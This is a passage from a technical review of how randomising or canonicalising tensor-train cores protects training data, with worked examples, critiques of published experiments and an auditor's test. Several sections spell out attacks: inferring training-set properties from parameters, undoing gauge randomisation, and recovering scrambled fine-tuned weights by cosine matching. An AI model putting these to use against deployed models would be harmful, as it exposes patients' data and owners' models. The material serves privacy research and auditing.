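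### How training leaves a trace of an irrelevant feature

The choice matters because training can store facts about the data that have no bearing on the task. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues explain the mechanism with a single neuron:

$$f = \phi(W_{\text{rel}}\,x_{\text{rel}} + W_{\text{irr}}\,x_{\text{irr}} + b)$$

The neuron has to learn the sign of $x_{\text{rel}}$. The other input, $x_{\text{irr}}$, is irrelevant, but it has the same value in every training example, either 1 or −1. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to the derivative of the loss $\mathcal{L}$. By the chain rule, the derivatives for the bias and the irrelevant weight are

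$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = \phi'\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\phi}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{\text{irr}}} = x_{\text{irr}}\,\phi'\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\phi} = x_{\text{irr}}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial b}$$

If $x_{\text{irr}}$ is always 1, the weight and the bias change by the same amount at every step, so their difference stays constant. Together they add $W_{\text{irr}} + b$ to the total, which only adds error, so training pushes this sum towards zero. Starting from a weight of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1, they end at 0.2 and −0.2.

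If $x_{\text{irr}}$ is always −1, the two changes are equal and opposite, so the sum stays at 0.6. Training now pushes $b - W_{\text{irr}}$ towards zero, and both parameters end at 0.3. An attacker who sees the parameters needs only to check whether the weight and the bias have the same sign.

Real features are rarely constant, but the same effect occurs, more weakly, when one value is more common than others. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the outcome of COVID-19 cases, then inferred from the parameters whether most training cases had been reported on odd or even dates. Tensor trains trained in the same way also leaked this information.

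The single neuron is an imperfect example of what a gauge transformation can remove, because its two versions also differ in their outputs. With $x_{\text{rel}} = 0$, the neuron trained on 1s has a total of 0 when $x_{\text{irr}}$ is 1 and −0.4 when it is −1. The neuron trained on −1s has totals of 0.6 and 0. Anyone who can query both values of $x_{\text{irr}}$ can therefore tell which one the neuron was trained on without seeing its parameters. Removing that trace requires changing the function, for example by setting the irrelevant weight to zero. In a tensor train, however, training also produces one of many equivalent sets of cores, and a gauge transformation can remove any trace of the training data in that choice without changing any predictions.

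### An attack on a canonical form is an attack on the function

A canonical form is a rule that picks one set of parameters for each function. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues state in Observation 1 that if an owner publishes the parameters picked by such a rule, every attack on those parameters gives the same result as some attack on the function alone.

For the proof, let $\pi(\theta)$ be the function that the parameters $\theta$ compute, and let $\alpha$ be the rule that assigns to each function $g$ parameters $\alpha(g)$ that compute it. An attack is any calculation $f$ that takes a set of parameters and returns a number, such as the probability that most training cases came from odd dates.

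1. Training produces the parameters $\theta$. The owner publishes $\hat\theta = \alpha(\pi(\theta))$, which compute the same function.
2. The attacker calculates $f(\hat\theta)$, which equals $f(\alpha(\pi(\theta)))$.
3. In that expression, $\theta$ appears only inside $\pi(\theta)$. Someone who knew the function but had never seen any parameters could apply $\alpha$, then $f$, and get the same number.

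The proof holds for any type of model and requires only that a rule exists, however long it takes to apply. For neural networks, one could define a canonical form by listing all the equivalent sets of weights in numerical order and taking the first, but there may be no practical way to find that set. Publishing it could then give attackers information they could not have worked out from the function themselves.

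"The function" here means the exact output for every possible input. A public calculator usually reveals less, since it may round its scores or not accept inputs for a patient with two cancer types. Someone with the cores can compute unrounded outputs for any patient.

An attacker with the cores of a clinical surrogate can also compute the sum of its two squared outputs, which cannot be recovered from its probabilities. This sum should be about 1 where the surrogate fits well, and the surrogate tends to fit best near its pivots, which in the clinical study were training patients. The sum might therefore help an attacker guess which patients served as pivots. The attacks in that study did not use the sum, so this possibility is untested. Observation 1 does not rule out such a leak, because the sum is part of the function as the proof defines it.

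### A unique canonical form for tensor trains

Theorem 2 gives a rule that works for tensor trains. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues prove that equivalent sets of cores have the same canonical form under this rule, that a single procedure covers almost every tensor train, and that the canonical cores vary smoothly with the original ones.

The procedure starts by choosing a reference value for each variable, such as 0. To find a variable's core, it tabulates the function's outputs for all inputs in which only that variable and its two neighbours may differ from their reference values. It then multiplies this table by the inverse of a smaller one, in which only two neighbouring variables may differ. The cores at the ends of the chain can be identity matrices. Every number in the calculation is an output of the function, so the owner's original cores cannot affect the result. The procedure is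 a form of cross interpolation with pivots fixed in advance.

Suppose the toy model had two more on-off inputs, with coefficients 3 and 4, so that its logit was

$$f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3 + 4x_4 - 1$$

There are 16 possible inputs. The canonical form uses the outputs for the 12 in which $x_1$ or $x_4$ is 0, and these determine the other four. For example,

$$f(1,1,1,1) = \begin{pmatrix} f(1,1,0,0) & f(1,1,1,0) \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} f(0,0,0,0) & f(0,0,1,0) \\ f(0,1,0,0) & f(0,1,1,0) \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} f(0,0,1,1) \\ f(0,1,1,1) \end{pmatrix}$$

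$$= \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ 8 \end{pmatrix} = 9$$

The formula for the logit also gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 − 1 = 9.

This works only if the matrix in the middle has an inverse. Its determinant is −6, the negative of the product of the coefficients of $x_2$ and $x_3$, so the calculation would fail if either coefficient were zero. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues show that the tensor trains for which some such matrix has no inverse form a set of measure zero, so picking cores at random has zero probability of producing one. They add that training will never produce one either.

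That seems too optimistic for clinical models. Some of the logistic regressions in the immunotherapy study had a penalty that can set coefficients to exactly zero, and a cancer type missing from the training data also gets a coefficient of zero. The model gives the same answers whether such an input is on or off, so TT-RSS builds a surrogate that ignores the input. The canonical form then requires inverting a matrix with two identical columns, which has no inverse. The same problem arises when a model has learned to ignore an irrelevant feature completely, which is the ideal outcome for privacy.

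A coefficient close to zero also magnifies small rounding errors. If the coefficient of $x_3$ were 0.001 instead of 3, the inverse would have entries of about 500. An owner can avoid this by dropping inputs that have no effect before computing the canonical form. Dropping them reveals nothing new, because anyone who runs the model can see that they have no effect.

The theorem's formula also assumes that the rank equals the number of functions in each variable's embedding. Both are 2 in the surrogates for logistic regressions, but the surrogates for neural networks have rank 5, so their canonical form would need outputs in which several variables on each side of a link differ from the reference. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues say the theorem is easy to extend to unequal dimensions.

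Smoothness is meant to show that the attack on the function is no harder than the attack on the parameters. The procedure only adds, multiplies and inverts matrices, and the inverse varies smoothly wherever it exists. So if an attack on the canonical cores responds smoothly to changes in them, the corresponding attack on the function is also smooth. But smoothness doesn't limit the number of queries or the computing time an attacker needs, and a smooth calculation can still magnify errors 500 times, as the inverse above does. The small number of outputs that the canonical form requires is better evidence that the two attacks are about equally hard.

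### Safe to publish because it is easy to extract

For a rank-2 tensor train with two values per variable, the first three variables require 8 outputs and each further variable adds 4. With $n$ variables the total is

$$8 + 4(n - 3) = 4n - 4$$

This gives 84 outputs for the 22 cores of a clinical surrogate, which has 84 independent parameters. If all the matrices have inverses, the exact values of these outputs are enough to work out the canonical cores and therefore the surrogate's output for every other input.

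These are outputs before squaring, and the class counts as one of the 22 variables. Someone who sees only probabilities does not know their signs or common factor, so they would need a different method. The count is for copying a model that is already a tensor train. TT-RSS needed up to 110,000 queries because it was approximating logistic regressions, whose scores do not have an exact tensor train of rank 2.

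Pareja Monturiol and colleagues also note that the canonical form can be computed from a small number of evaluations of the function. Publishing the canonical cores is therefore harmless, because anyone who could query the function exactly could have computed them. For the same reason, an owner who allows such queries cannot keep the function secret. The method prevents leaks through the choice of parameters, but it does not prevent copying. If the function itself contains a secret, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression, the canonical cores contain it too.

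Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues compare their result to program obfuscation, which aims to rewrite a program so that its code reveals no more than its inputs and outputs do. They cite Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, who proved that no method can do this for every program. The counterexample is a program that reveals a secret when given its own code as input, and someone who can only send queries does not have that code.

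Functions that can be learned exactly from a few queries are easy to obfuscate. The obfuscator queries the program until it has learned the function, then writes new code from the answers alone, so the new code contains nothing from the old code except what the answers revealed. The canonical form does this for tensor trains, so it does not overcome the obstacle that Barak and colleagues found.

The condition on invertible matrices excludes the hard cases. Consider a program that outputs 1 for a single password and 0 for everything else. This is a tensor train of rank one, in which each core holds a 1 for the correct character and a 0 for every other. Unless the reference input is very close to the password, every output the procedure looks up is 0, so the matrices it needs to invert are all zeros. An attacker sending queries would also see only zeros until they guessed the password, whereas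 someone with the cores could read it off directly. A classifier with narrow peaks and outputs near zero elsewhere is closer to this case than one would expect from the theorem's phrase "measure zero".

### Three ways to treat the cores

The two groups describe three procedures for removing traces of training:

| Procedure | What can survive from the original cores | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
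| Unique canonical form | Nothing | The reference matrices have inverses |
| Singular value decomposition, then random signs | Nothing | The singular values at each link are all different |
| Random orthogonal matrices alone | The size of each core, among other things | None |

The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the canonical form that physicists normally use. It works along the chain and adjusts each core until

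$$\sum_{x} G_k(x)^{\mathsf T}\,G_k(x) = I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. It also puts the $r$ numbers passed along each link in order of their singular values. For real-valued cores, only signs remain undecided. At any link, one can reverse the sign of a column in one core and of the matching row in the next without changing the function. The signs that come out of the computation can depend on the cores that went in, and Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues found that they still carried a faint trace of the training data. Multiplying by random diagonal matrices of 1s and −1s removed it.

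Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues justify this by comparing two owners. One applies the SVD and random signs to the trained cores, while the other first computes the unique canonical form and then does the same. The SVD gives both owners the same cores apart from signs, and randomisation makes every pattern of signs equally likely for both. The first procedure is therefore as safe as the second, which Observation 1 covers. If two singular values at a link are equal, the SVD also leaves a rotation undecided, which random signs would not cover. They also leave open whether the SVD form is as smooth as their own.

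For the voice classifiers, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues used random orthogonal matrices $W_k$, which are rotations, possibly combined with reflections:

$$\widetilde G_k(x_k) = W_{k-1}^{\mathsf T}\,G_k(x_k)\,W_k$$

The paper describes no canonical form before the randomisation step. It uses random matrices rather than the unique canonical form because any pattern in the function would still show up in the canonical cores. Random matrices make such a pattern harder to see in the individual entries, but the function still contains it. The randomisation stops only attackers who read the entries as they stand, because anyone with the randomised file can run the model, or undo the randomisation by computing the canonical form from the cores.

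### What random rotations leave behind

Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths, so multiplying a core by them does not change the sum of its squared entries. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues mention this as an advantage because it keeps the calculations numerically stable. It also means rotations cannot hide a difference in scale between the cores. The papers do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the formula.

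Suppose two training runs end with the same toy function, but in the second run the first core is ten times larger and the second core ten times smaller. The owner applies the rotation from the start of this section to both:

| Version | First core, sum of squares | Second core, sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 4 |
| Original, rotated | 3 | 4 |
| Rescaled | 300 | 0.04 |
| Rescaled, rotated | 300 | 0.04 |

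Any other rotation would give the same sums. The two versions agree on every input, so no query can distinguish them, but someone with the files can easily tell them apart. If the scale depended on the training data, the published cores would reveal something that the function does not. Observation 1 excludes this kind of leak for a canonical form.

Random orthogonal matrices preserve more than the sizes of the cores. An orthogonal two-by-two matrix has one free angle, so the 21 links of a clinical surrogate have 21 free angles in total. A full gauge transformation has 84 free numbers. Random orthogonal matrices therefore leave 63 numbers that the function does not determine and that still depend on the owner's original cores.

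Whether those numbers contain anything sensitive depends on where the cores came from. Cores straight from TT-RSS cannot hold a trace of the original network's weights, because the algorithm has no access to them, but they might hold a trace of the pivots. Before the randomisation, the voice surrogates were retrained for ten epochs on recordings with the same imbalance of accents as the networks' training data. This retraining could have changed the scales in a way that depends on the majority accent.

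Training may not leave usable information about the data in the scales of the cores. In plain gradient descent with very small steps, the difference between the sums of squares of two neighbouring cores stays at its starting value whatever the data are. Larger steps, or optimisers such as Adam that adjust the step for each parameter separately, can change this difference, but the effect on the scales could be too small or too irregular to exploit.

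The attack on the randomised voice classifiers, which fed the raw entries to a logistic regression, did no better than chance. This does not show that the randomised cores leak nothing. A random orthogonal matrix is as likely as its negative, so every entry of a randomised core is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever data the model learned from. A logistic regression can therefore do no better than ignore the entries and guess. It would fail even if the sum of squares of a single core always revealed the majority accent. A fairer test would give the attacker the sums of squares.

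In the clinical study, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues write only that they randomised the cores "via a gauge transformation". They cite the proof by Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues for the claim that the parameters then reveal nothing beyond the model's outputs. The proof supports that claim if they first put the model in a canonical form, but not if they used orthogonal matrices alone. The code for both studies is public, so an owner can check it for the canonical-form step before reusing it.

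The owner can also test whether the procedure preserves the scale, without having to read code. The owner copies a surrogate, multiplies one core of the copy by 10 and divides the next by 10, then randomises both the original and the copy. If the sum of squares of each rescaled core still differs by a factor of 100 between the two, the procedure has preserved the scale.

The remedy requires little extra work, and Pareja Monturiol and colleagues already use most of it in the same paper. When they reconstruct a quantum state, they adjust the cores to satisfy the identity condition from the SVD form, and they point out that only orthogonal matrices (or their complex equivalents) then remain undetermined. In a clinical surrogate, the condition fixes three numbers at each link, which accounts for the 63 that rotations alone do not randomise. Every core except the last then has a sum of squares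 of exactly 2, regardless of training, and the function determines the size of the last one. If the owner then draws orthogonal matrices uniformly at random, this randomises the remaining 21 angles, and the published cores depend only on the function and the random draw.

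## What randomisation protects at each level of access

Randomising the cores of a tensor train leaves its outputs unchanged, so it does not protect against an attacker who sees only labels or scores. It can help only against an attacker who can read the parameters, by removing whatever information the cores hold beyond what the outputs reveal. Three experiments have tested this, on COVID-19 records, voice recordings and the immunotherapy cohorts. In each, attacks on the raw randomised cores did about as well as guessing. How reassuring that is depends on how much the model's outputs reveal. José Ramón Pareja Monturiol co-wrote all three studies, so they are not independent tests of the method.

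### COVID-19 outcomes and report dates

Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues trained models to predict whether a COVID-19 patient would die or recover. They used about 43,000 case records from Argentina and Colombia, half of them deaths. The inputs were country, age, gender, symptoms and whether the report date was odd or even. This last input has practically no correlation with the outcome (−0.002), so a good model should ignore it.

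For each level of imbalance, the researchers drew 200 data sets, half with mostly odd dates and half with mostly even ones, and trained 100 models on each. The attacker received the parameters of models from some of the data sets, along with the correct answers, and trained a second classifier on them. This classifier then had to tell whether odd or even dates were in the majority for models from other data sets. The table gives its accuracy when 80% of the dates were of one kind:

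| Parameters the attacker sees | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neural network | about 78% |
| Tensor train, as trained | about 78% |
| Tensor train, SVD form | about 56% |
| Tensor train, SVD form with random signs | chance |
| Tensor train, unique canonical form | chance |

The neural networks had 614 parameters and the tensor trains had 40, but both leaked about equally before treatment, so having fewer parameters did not protect the tensor trains.

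The result for the unique canonical form is the best evidence that fixing the gauge removes information about the dates. This form contains no random numbers that could disrupt the attack, and its entries depend only on the model's outputs. A six-layer network trained on thousands of examples still extracted no information about the dates from these entries. The outputs probably held very little information about the dates, and the trained cores held much more.

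These tensor trains were trained directly on the patient records, so gradient descent could leave traces in their cores. Cores taken directly from TT-RSS were not trained this way, so randomisation has less to remove from them.

### Voices and accents

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues wanted a more realistic test, because a developer would probably drop an irrelevant input such as the date before training. Their voice experiment used accent, which a developer could not simply delete from the inputs. The networks classified speakers by gender, and the attacker tried to find out whether most training speakers had an accent from England or Canada.

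The networks had one hidden layer of 50 neurons. For each of 13 accent mixtures, from 1% to 99% English, the researchers made ten overlapping data sets and trained 25 networks on each. They paired opposite mixtures, such as 10% and 90%, and trained a logistic regression to tell the two groups of networks apart. One version of the attack used the networks' parameters, and another used only the labels for 100 recordings, 25 for each combination of gender and accent.

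The attack on the networks' parameters identified the majority accent almost every time, even when the split was only 60 to 40. The attack on the labels also identified it, more reliably as the imbalance grew, because the accents in the training data affected how well a network classified speakers with each accent. For the plain tensor trains, the two attacks did about equally well. After randomisation, the parameter attack's accuracy fell to 50%, while the label attack's results did not change.

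Unlike in the COVID-19 experiment, the outputs here contain the secret. Anyone with the randomised file can run it on the same 100 recordings and do as well as the label attack. The 50% is therefore weak evidence about the risk of publishing the file.

The near-perfect result for the original networks may also be partly due to the test design. Each comparison used 500 networks, 25 from each of 20 data sets. The researchers used tenfold cross-validation, training the attack on nine-tenths of the networks and testing it on the rest. Unless they kept all the networks from a data set in the same fold, the attack could have learned to recognise the data sets instead of the accents. The COVID-19 experiment avoided this problem by testing on models from data sets that the attacker had not seen.

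Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues describe their results as upper bounds on what a realistic attacker could achieve, because nobody would have so many labelled models. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues describe theirs as lower bounds, because logistic regression is a simple attack. Both points hold for both experiments. A real attacker may have less data but a better method, so a failed attack does not set an upper bound on the leakage.

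### Clinical surrogates built from labels

For the immunotherapy models, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues built surrogates from the originals' labels alone, which corresponds to a discretisation level of $b = 2$. They randomised the cores and then repeated the cohort attack, with these Hamming scores:

| Original model | Surrogate's labels | Surrogate's scores | Randomised cores | Rebuilt coefficients |
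|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.667 | 0.823 | 0.512 | 0.746 |
| Neural network | 0.576 | 0.618 | 0.506 | – |

Someone with the file can run the surrogate and use the attack on scores, so leakage under parameter access is at least 0.823 for the logistic regression and at least 0.618 for the neural network, although the column for randomised cores suggests that this person learns almost nothing. With six cohorts to guess, 0.823 means about one mistake per model, compared with three for random guessing.

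The attack on the cores failed because its input was a list of numbers, 168 for the surrogate of a logistic regression, scrambled differently in every file. To work out one patient's score from them, the second classifier would have had to learn how to evaluate a tensor train. It was a general-purpose network with hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons, and nothing steered it towards this calculation. An attacker who runs the surrogate doesn't have to learn the calculation, because the surrogate performs it.

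An attacker can also rebuild the logistic regression's coefficients from the surrogate's scores, and an attack on these coefficients reaches 0.746. This is worse than attacking the surrogate's scores directly, although attacking the coefficients worked slightly better with the original models. The difference probably arises because a surrogate is not an exact logistic regression. Reducing it to 22 coefficients discards part of its function, and that part can also depend on the training cohorts. Combining the scores with the rebuilt coefficients might work better than using either alone.

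Even at 0.823, publishing the surrogate reveals less than publishing the original model, where the logistic regression's coefficients gave 0.933 and running the neural network gave 0.861. The improvement is large for the neural network, but it comes from building the surrogate from labels and from TT-RSS's approximations, not from the randomisation.

These figures are for surrogates of models trained in a single run. The labels of averaged models like LORIS reveal more, so a surrogate built from them could leak more than 0.823.

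The researchers also repeated the separate test for the 35 Kato patients. Against the surrogates of logistic regressions, the attack was right in 54% of cases using labels, 58% using scores and 55% using rebuilt coefficients. They conclude that the surrogates do not reveal the cohort at any level of access. For coefficients, the fall from 71% with the original models to 55% is convincing. The evidence for scores is weaker. The attack reached only 62% with the original models' scores, and the results varied by about five percentage points, so a small leak could easily remain.

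### Undoing the randomisation

An attacker who wants to study the cores themselves can remove the randomness first. Take the toy model from the previous section after its random rotation. The first core holds (0.6, −0.8) for $x_1 = 0$ and (1.4, −0.2) for $x_1 = 1$. The attacker puts these rows into a matrix $A$ and inserts $A^{-1}A$ between the two cores:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 1.4 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 1.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\begin{pmatrix} 1.4 \\ -0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

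The first core becomes the identity matrix. The second holds −1, 0, 1 and 2, the model's outputs for its four possible inputs. The attacker would get the same four numbers from the original cores or any other scrambling of them, so the result does not depend on the owner's random numbers.

With 22 cores, the attacker can use the unique canonical form or the SVD form, both of which are easy to compute. *Les Houches Lecture Notes on Tensor Networks* (2025) treats canonical forms as ordinary tools that physicists use to simplify calculations and keep them numerically stable. The SVD form leaves signs undecided, but the attacker can fix them with a rule such as making the largest entry in each column positive.

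The attacker then applies the same procedure to every shadow surrogate. Each position in the list now has the same meaning in every file, so a classifier can compare the files directly. The attack in the clinical study used the randomised cores without this step, so its result of 0.512 does not measure how well an attack on the canonical cores would do. Such an attack could even outperform the attack on scores, because the canonical cores describe the surrogate's output for every possible input, while the attack on scores used the output for only 100 patients.

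In the COVID-19 experiment, the attack on canonical cores failed because the outputs revealed little. The voice classifiers' outputs reveal the accent, so their canonical cores would also contain that information.

### What the defenders claim

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues claim that randomisation reduces parameter access to black-box access. They do not claim that the cores are safe from someone who runs the surrogate, and they point out that an attacker with the parameters can compute outputs. They say they tested each source of information separately to see what it contributes. For logistic regression, they expect a real attacker to rebuild the coefficients, and they report how well that works. They also say that they measured the protection of the outputs against particular attacks but did not prove it. *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (2026) makes a similarly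 cautious claim, that the freedom to rewrite the cores protects against "some forms of data extraction".

If the procedure meets the conditions in the previous section, the reduction to black-box access lets the owner judge the risk of publishing the file by studying the surrogate's exact outputs, without considering every way of reading the cores.

The abstract of the clinical study's first version describes the method as "reducing white-box attacks to random guessing". This refers to the result of one attack, which made no use of the attacker's ability to run the surrogate. A hospital deciding whether to publish a model could misread it as meaning that the file reveals nothing about its patients.

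### What the pivots can reveal

The choice of pivots can also give a surrogate information that was never in the original's outputs. In the clinical study, the pivots were training patients. If a logistic regression was trained on Cho1 and MSK2, about five of its surrogate's 50 pivots would be MSK2 patients, compared with none if it was trained on Cho1 alone.

The results for the separate cohorts suggest that this could matter. All the columns are for logistic regression:

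| Cohort | Original's labels | Surrogate's labels | Surrogate's scores | Rebuilt coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho1 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Cho2 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| MSK1 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Shim | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| MSK2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Kato | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

For five of the cohorts, the surrogate's scores reveal slightly less than the original's labels. For MSK2 they reveal far more, even though TT-RSS used only labels from the original. In the first version of the study, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues argued that the surrogate cannot leak more than access to the original's labels would. The MSK2 results show that this claim is wrong if it refers to the labels of the 100 patients in the attack.

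One explanation is that TT-RSS used many more labels. Only about five of those 100 patients would come from MSK2, and their labels may not change when the model's coefficients shift a little. TT-RSS made up to 110,000 queries, many of them for recombined patients who, like the MSK2 patients, had none of the sixteen cancer types. With those labels, it could locate the decision boundary for such patients much more precisely.

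The pivots are another possible explanation. A surrogate tends to be most accurate near its pivots, so it may behave differently on MSK2 patients when some of them served as pivots, regardless of what the original had learned. The published figures are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. A smaller effect could come from the training set's means and standard deviations, which the researchers used to convert the surrogates from standardised to raw inputs.

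In the voice experiment, the pivots came from held-out speakers, so they could not expose an individual training speaker, but their mix of accents matched the training data. When 99% of the training speakers were English, nearly all of the 100 pivots were English too. The pivots and the later retraining could both leak the majority accent even if the original network's labels did not.

An owner can prevent leakage through the pivots by choosing them and the scaling of the inputs without using the training data, for example from a public cohort of similar patients. The queries are then fixed in advance, and the surrogate depends on the training data only through the original classifier's answers, so no attack on the surrogate can do better than the best possible attack on those answers. This limit is weak for a logistic regression, because 110,000 labels can reveal the ratios of its coefficients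 quite precisely.

### A test for auditors

An auditor can test a randomised surrogate before its owner publishes it. The auditor needs shadow models, as in the clinical study, but has to attack the surrogate in the ways that someone who has the file would.

1. Train shadow models on known combinations of cohorts, using the same procedure as for the real model, including any averaging. Draw a new sample of patients for each one, so that the attack cannot succeed by recognising a data set. Convert every shadow model with the settings intended for publication.
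2. Attack the surrogates' labels and scores. Include enough patients from each cohort, and add some artificial patients, since someone with the file can enter any values. Repeat the attack with more inputs until the result stops improving.
3. Attack the cores as published, then in canonical form. Also try the sum of squares of each core, which random rotations do not change, and the coefficients rebuilt from the scores if the original is a logistic regression. Finally, give one classifier all of this information together.
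4. Check that the attack on the cores can find a trace when there is one. In the surrogates for one cohort, multiply the first core by 10 and divide the second by 10, then publish the cores without randomising them. An attack that misses such an obvious difference is too weak to clear a model.
5. Test the pivots separately by converting the same original many times. Draw the pivots from Cho1 in half of the conversions and from Cho1 and MSK2 in the other half. If an attack can tell the two halves apart, the information must come from the pivots, because the original is the same in both.

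The auditor should report the highest result from steps 2 and 3 as the risk of publishing the file. If the attack on the cores does worse than the attack on the scores, the attack on the cores is flawed. If the published cores reveal more than the canonical ones, either the randomisation has failed to remove some information or the attack on the canonical cores needs improvement. The sums of squares can help to determine which.

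The fifth step also works for individual patients. If the owner of a model trained on the 964 patients of Cho1 converts it 2,000 times, choosing 50 pivots at random each time, each patient will be a pivot in about 100 of the conversions. The auditor compares the surrogate's score for that patient in those conversions with its score in the others, and does the same with the sum of the squared outputs. The AUC formula that Knolle and colleagues used for patients in the training set then gives a risk for each patient. An average over all 964 could hide a few patients with unusual records, whose presence among the pivots changes the surrogate much more than anyone else's.

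## Randomised weights in neural networks

Neural networks, like tensor trains, can compute the same function with many different sets of parameters. Developers have used this freedom, and related kinds of scrambling, to protect models and the text users send them. Researchers have attacked these schemes much harder than they have attacked randomised tensor trains. Several prominent schemes failed because the scrambling left some informative quantity unchanged.

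### Which changes preserve the function

As the first section explained, reordering a ReLU network's neurons or rescaling their weights leaves its function unchanged. This works because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and neither change mixes neurons. Suppose the owner instead mixes two neurons with the rotation $Y$ from the tensor-train example, and their values before ReLU are (3, −4). Applying ReLU first gives (3, 0), which rotates to (1.8, −2.4). Rotating first gives (−1.4, −4.8), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). The results differ, so later layers cannot undo the rotation.

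Transformers, the networks behind large language models, do allow some rotations. They keep a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token, and each layer reads this list and adds to it. In many models, a layer first applies RMSNorm, which divides the list by its root-mean-square size. A rotation leaves that size unchanged. For example, $Y$ turns (3, 4) into (5, 0), and both have a size of 3.54. *ARO* (2026) explains that the owner can therefore rotate the hidden state and adjust every matrix that reads or writes it without changing the model's outputs. All layers must share one rotation because they add to the same list.

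Attention heads, which move information between tokens, allow more changes that leave the output the same. A head computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, and their dot product determines how much the first token draws on the second. If the owner multiplies every query by an invertible matrix and every key by the inverse transpose of that matrix, the dot products do not change. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this change, a similar one for the values a head passes on, and the reordering of whole heads. The matrices cancel, as in a gauge transformation, because no non-linear function comes between them.

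In a tensor train, the only operation between cores is multiplication, so any invertible matrix will do at every link. This makes a large difference to how many of the stored numbers are redundant:

| Model | Numbers stored | Redundant numbers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical surrogate of a logistic regression | 168 | 84 | 50% |
| Clinical surrogate of a neural network | 1,020 | about 565 | 55% |
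| Clinical neural network, if it uses ReLU | 818 | 38 | 5% |
| BERT-Base, a language model (attention heads only) | 110 million | about 1.2 million | 1% |

The figure for BERT-Base comes from its 144 heads, each of which allows two invertible 64-by-64 matrices. Reordering does not appear in the table because it only moves numbers around.

### Why no simple canonical form covers every network

For a small ReLU network, an owner could scale each neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and then sort the neurons by their first weight. For many networks, this picks a single set of parameters from those that compute the same function, but it fails if a neuron never switches on or two neurons have the same first weight. It also doesn't account for the other function-preserving changes that Grillo and Montúfar found in some architectures.

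One could test whether two networks compute the same function by putting both in canonical form and comparing the results. Jagielski and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no procedure can quickly put every network in canonical form unless P equals NP.

Transformers have the further difficulty that their symmetries overlap. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares transformers trained from different random starts and finds that their hidden states match after a rotation, but their parameters do not. A search over the parameters could match heads, neurons and scales, but could not also find the rotation that made the hidden states agree, because several parameter settings of each component compute the same function.

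An owner can still use a rule to remove some of the freedom in choosing parameters for the same function. But the proof that canonical parameters reveal only the function does not cover the choices the rule leaves open, and training can leave traces in those choices.

### Property inference that ignores neuron order

Ateniese and colleagues introduced property inference, using a second classifier trained on the parameters of shadow models. *Inference Attacks* (2024) reports that this method worked poorly on neural networks, partly because equivalent networks can store their neurons in many orders.

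In 2018 Ganju and colleagues removed that obstacle with an attack that sums results over each layer's neurons, so their order doesn't matter. A final network then takes one total per layer as input, as *Lessons Learned* describes. The attack raised the lowest accuracy by 30 percentage points over the baseline method and the highest by 27. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* later extended the approach to convolutional networks with up to eight layers.

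In the two-neuron network from the first section, multiplying each neuron's weight on $x_1$ by its output weight and adding the products gives 2 × 3 + 1 × (−2) = 4. Swapping the neurons doesn't change this total. Rescaling doesn't either, because multiplying the 2 by 10 and dividing the 3 by 10 leaves their product at 6. The total is also the slope of the logit in $x_1$ when both neurons are on, so an attacker with score access could measure and use it without seeing any weights.

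### Models split between a device and protected hardware

Some companies want to run their models on customers' phones or computers without letting the customers copy them. They can use a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose contents even the device's owner cannot read. It is too slow to run a whole language model, so it handles the light non-linear steps while the graphics processor does the large matrix multiplications using scrambled weights. The trusted environment then unscrambles the results.

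The attacker owns the device, can query the model, and sees everything outside the protected part, including the scrambled weights. The company wants to keep secret the weights it obtained by fine-tuning a public model on its own data. The defence is meant to leave the attacker no better off than someone who can only query the model, which is also the purpose of randomising a tensor train.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, showed that most of the fast schemes relied on reordering and rescaling the columns of each weight matrix. Neither operation changes a column's direction, and fine-tuning barely changes it either. Suppose a public model has the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3), and fine-tuning turns them into (3.1, 4.0) and (4.0, −2.8). The company swaps them, halves one and doubles the other:

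| Scrambled column | Cosine with public (3, 4) | Cosine with public (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| (2.0, −1.4) | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| (6.2, 8.0) | 0.9999 | 0.02 |

The attacker can immediately match each scrambled column to its public partner. Stretching the first scrambled column to the length of its partner gives (4.10, −2.87), close to the secret (4.0, −2.8). A little training on data labelled by the model then corrects the lengths.

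On real models, this attack returned at least 99.98% of the columns to their original positions. For an image classifier with 100 classes, the rebuilt models were 87% to 90% accurate, depending on the scheme. An attacker who fine-tuned the public model without using the scrambled weights reached 44% accuracy, and one with the unprotected weights reached 93%.

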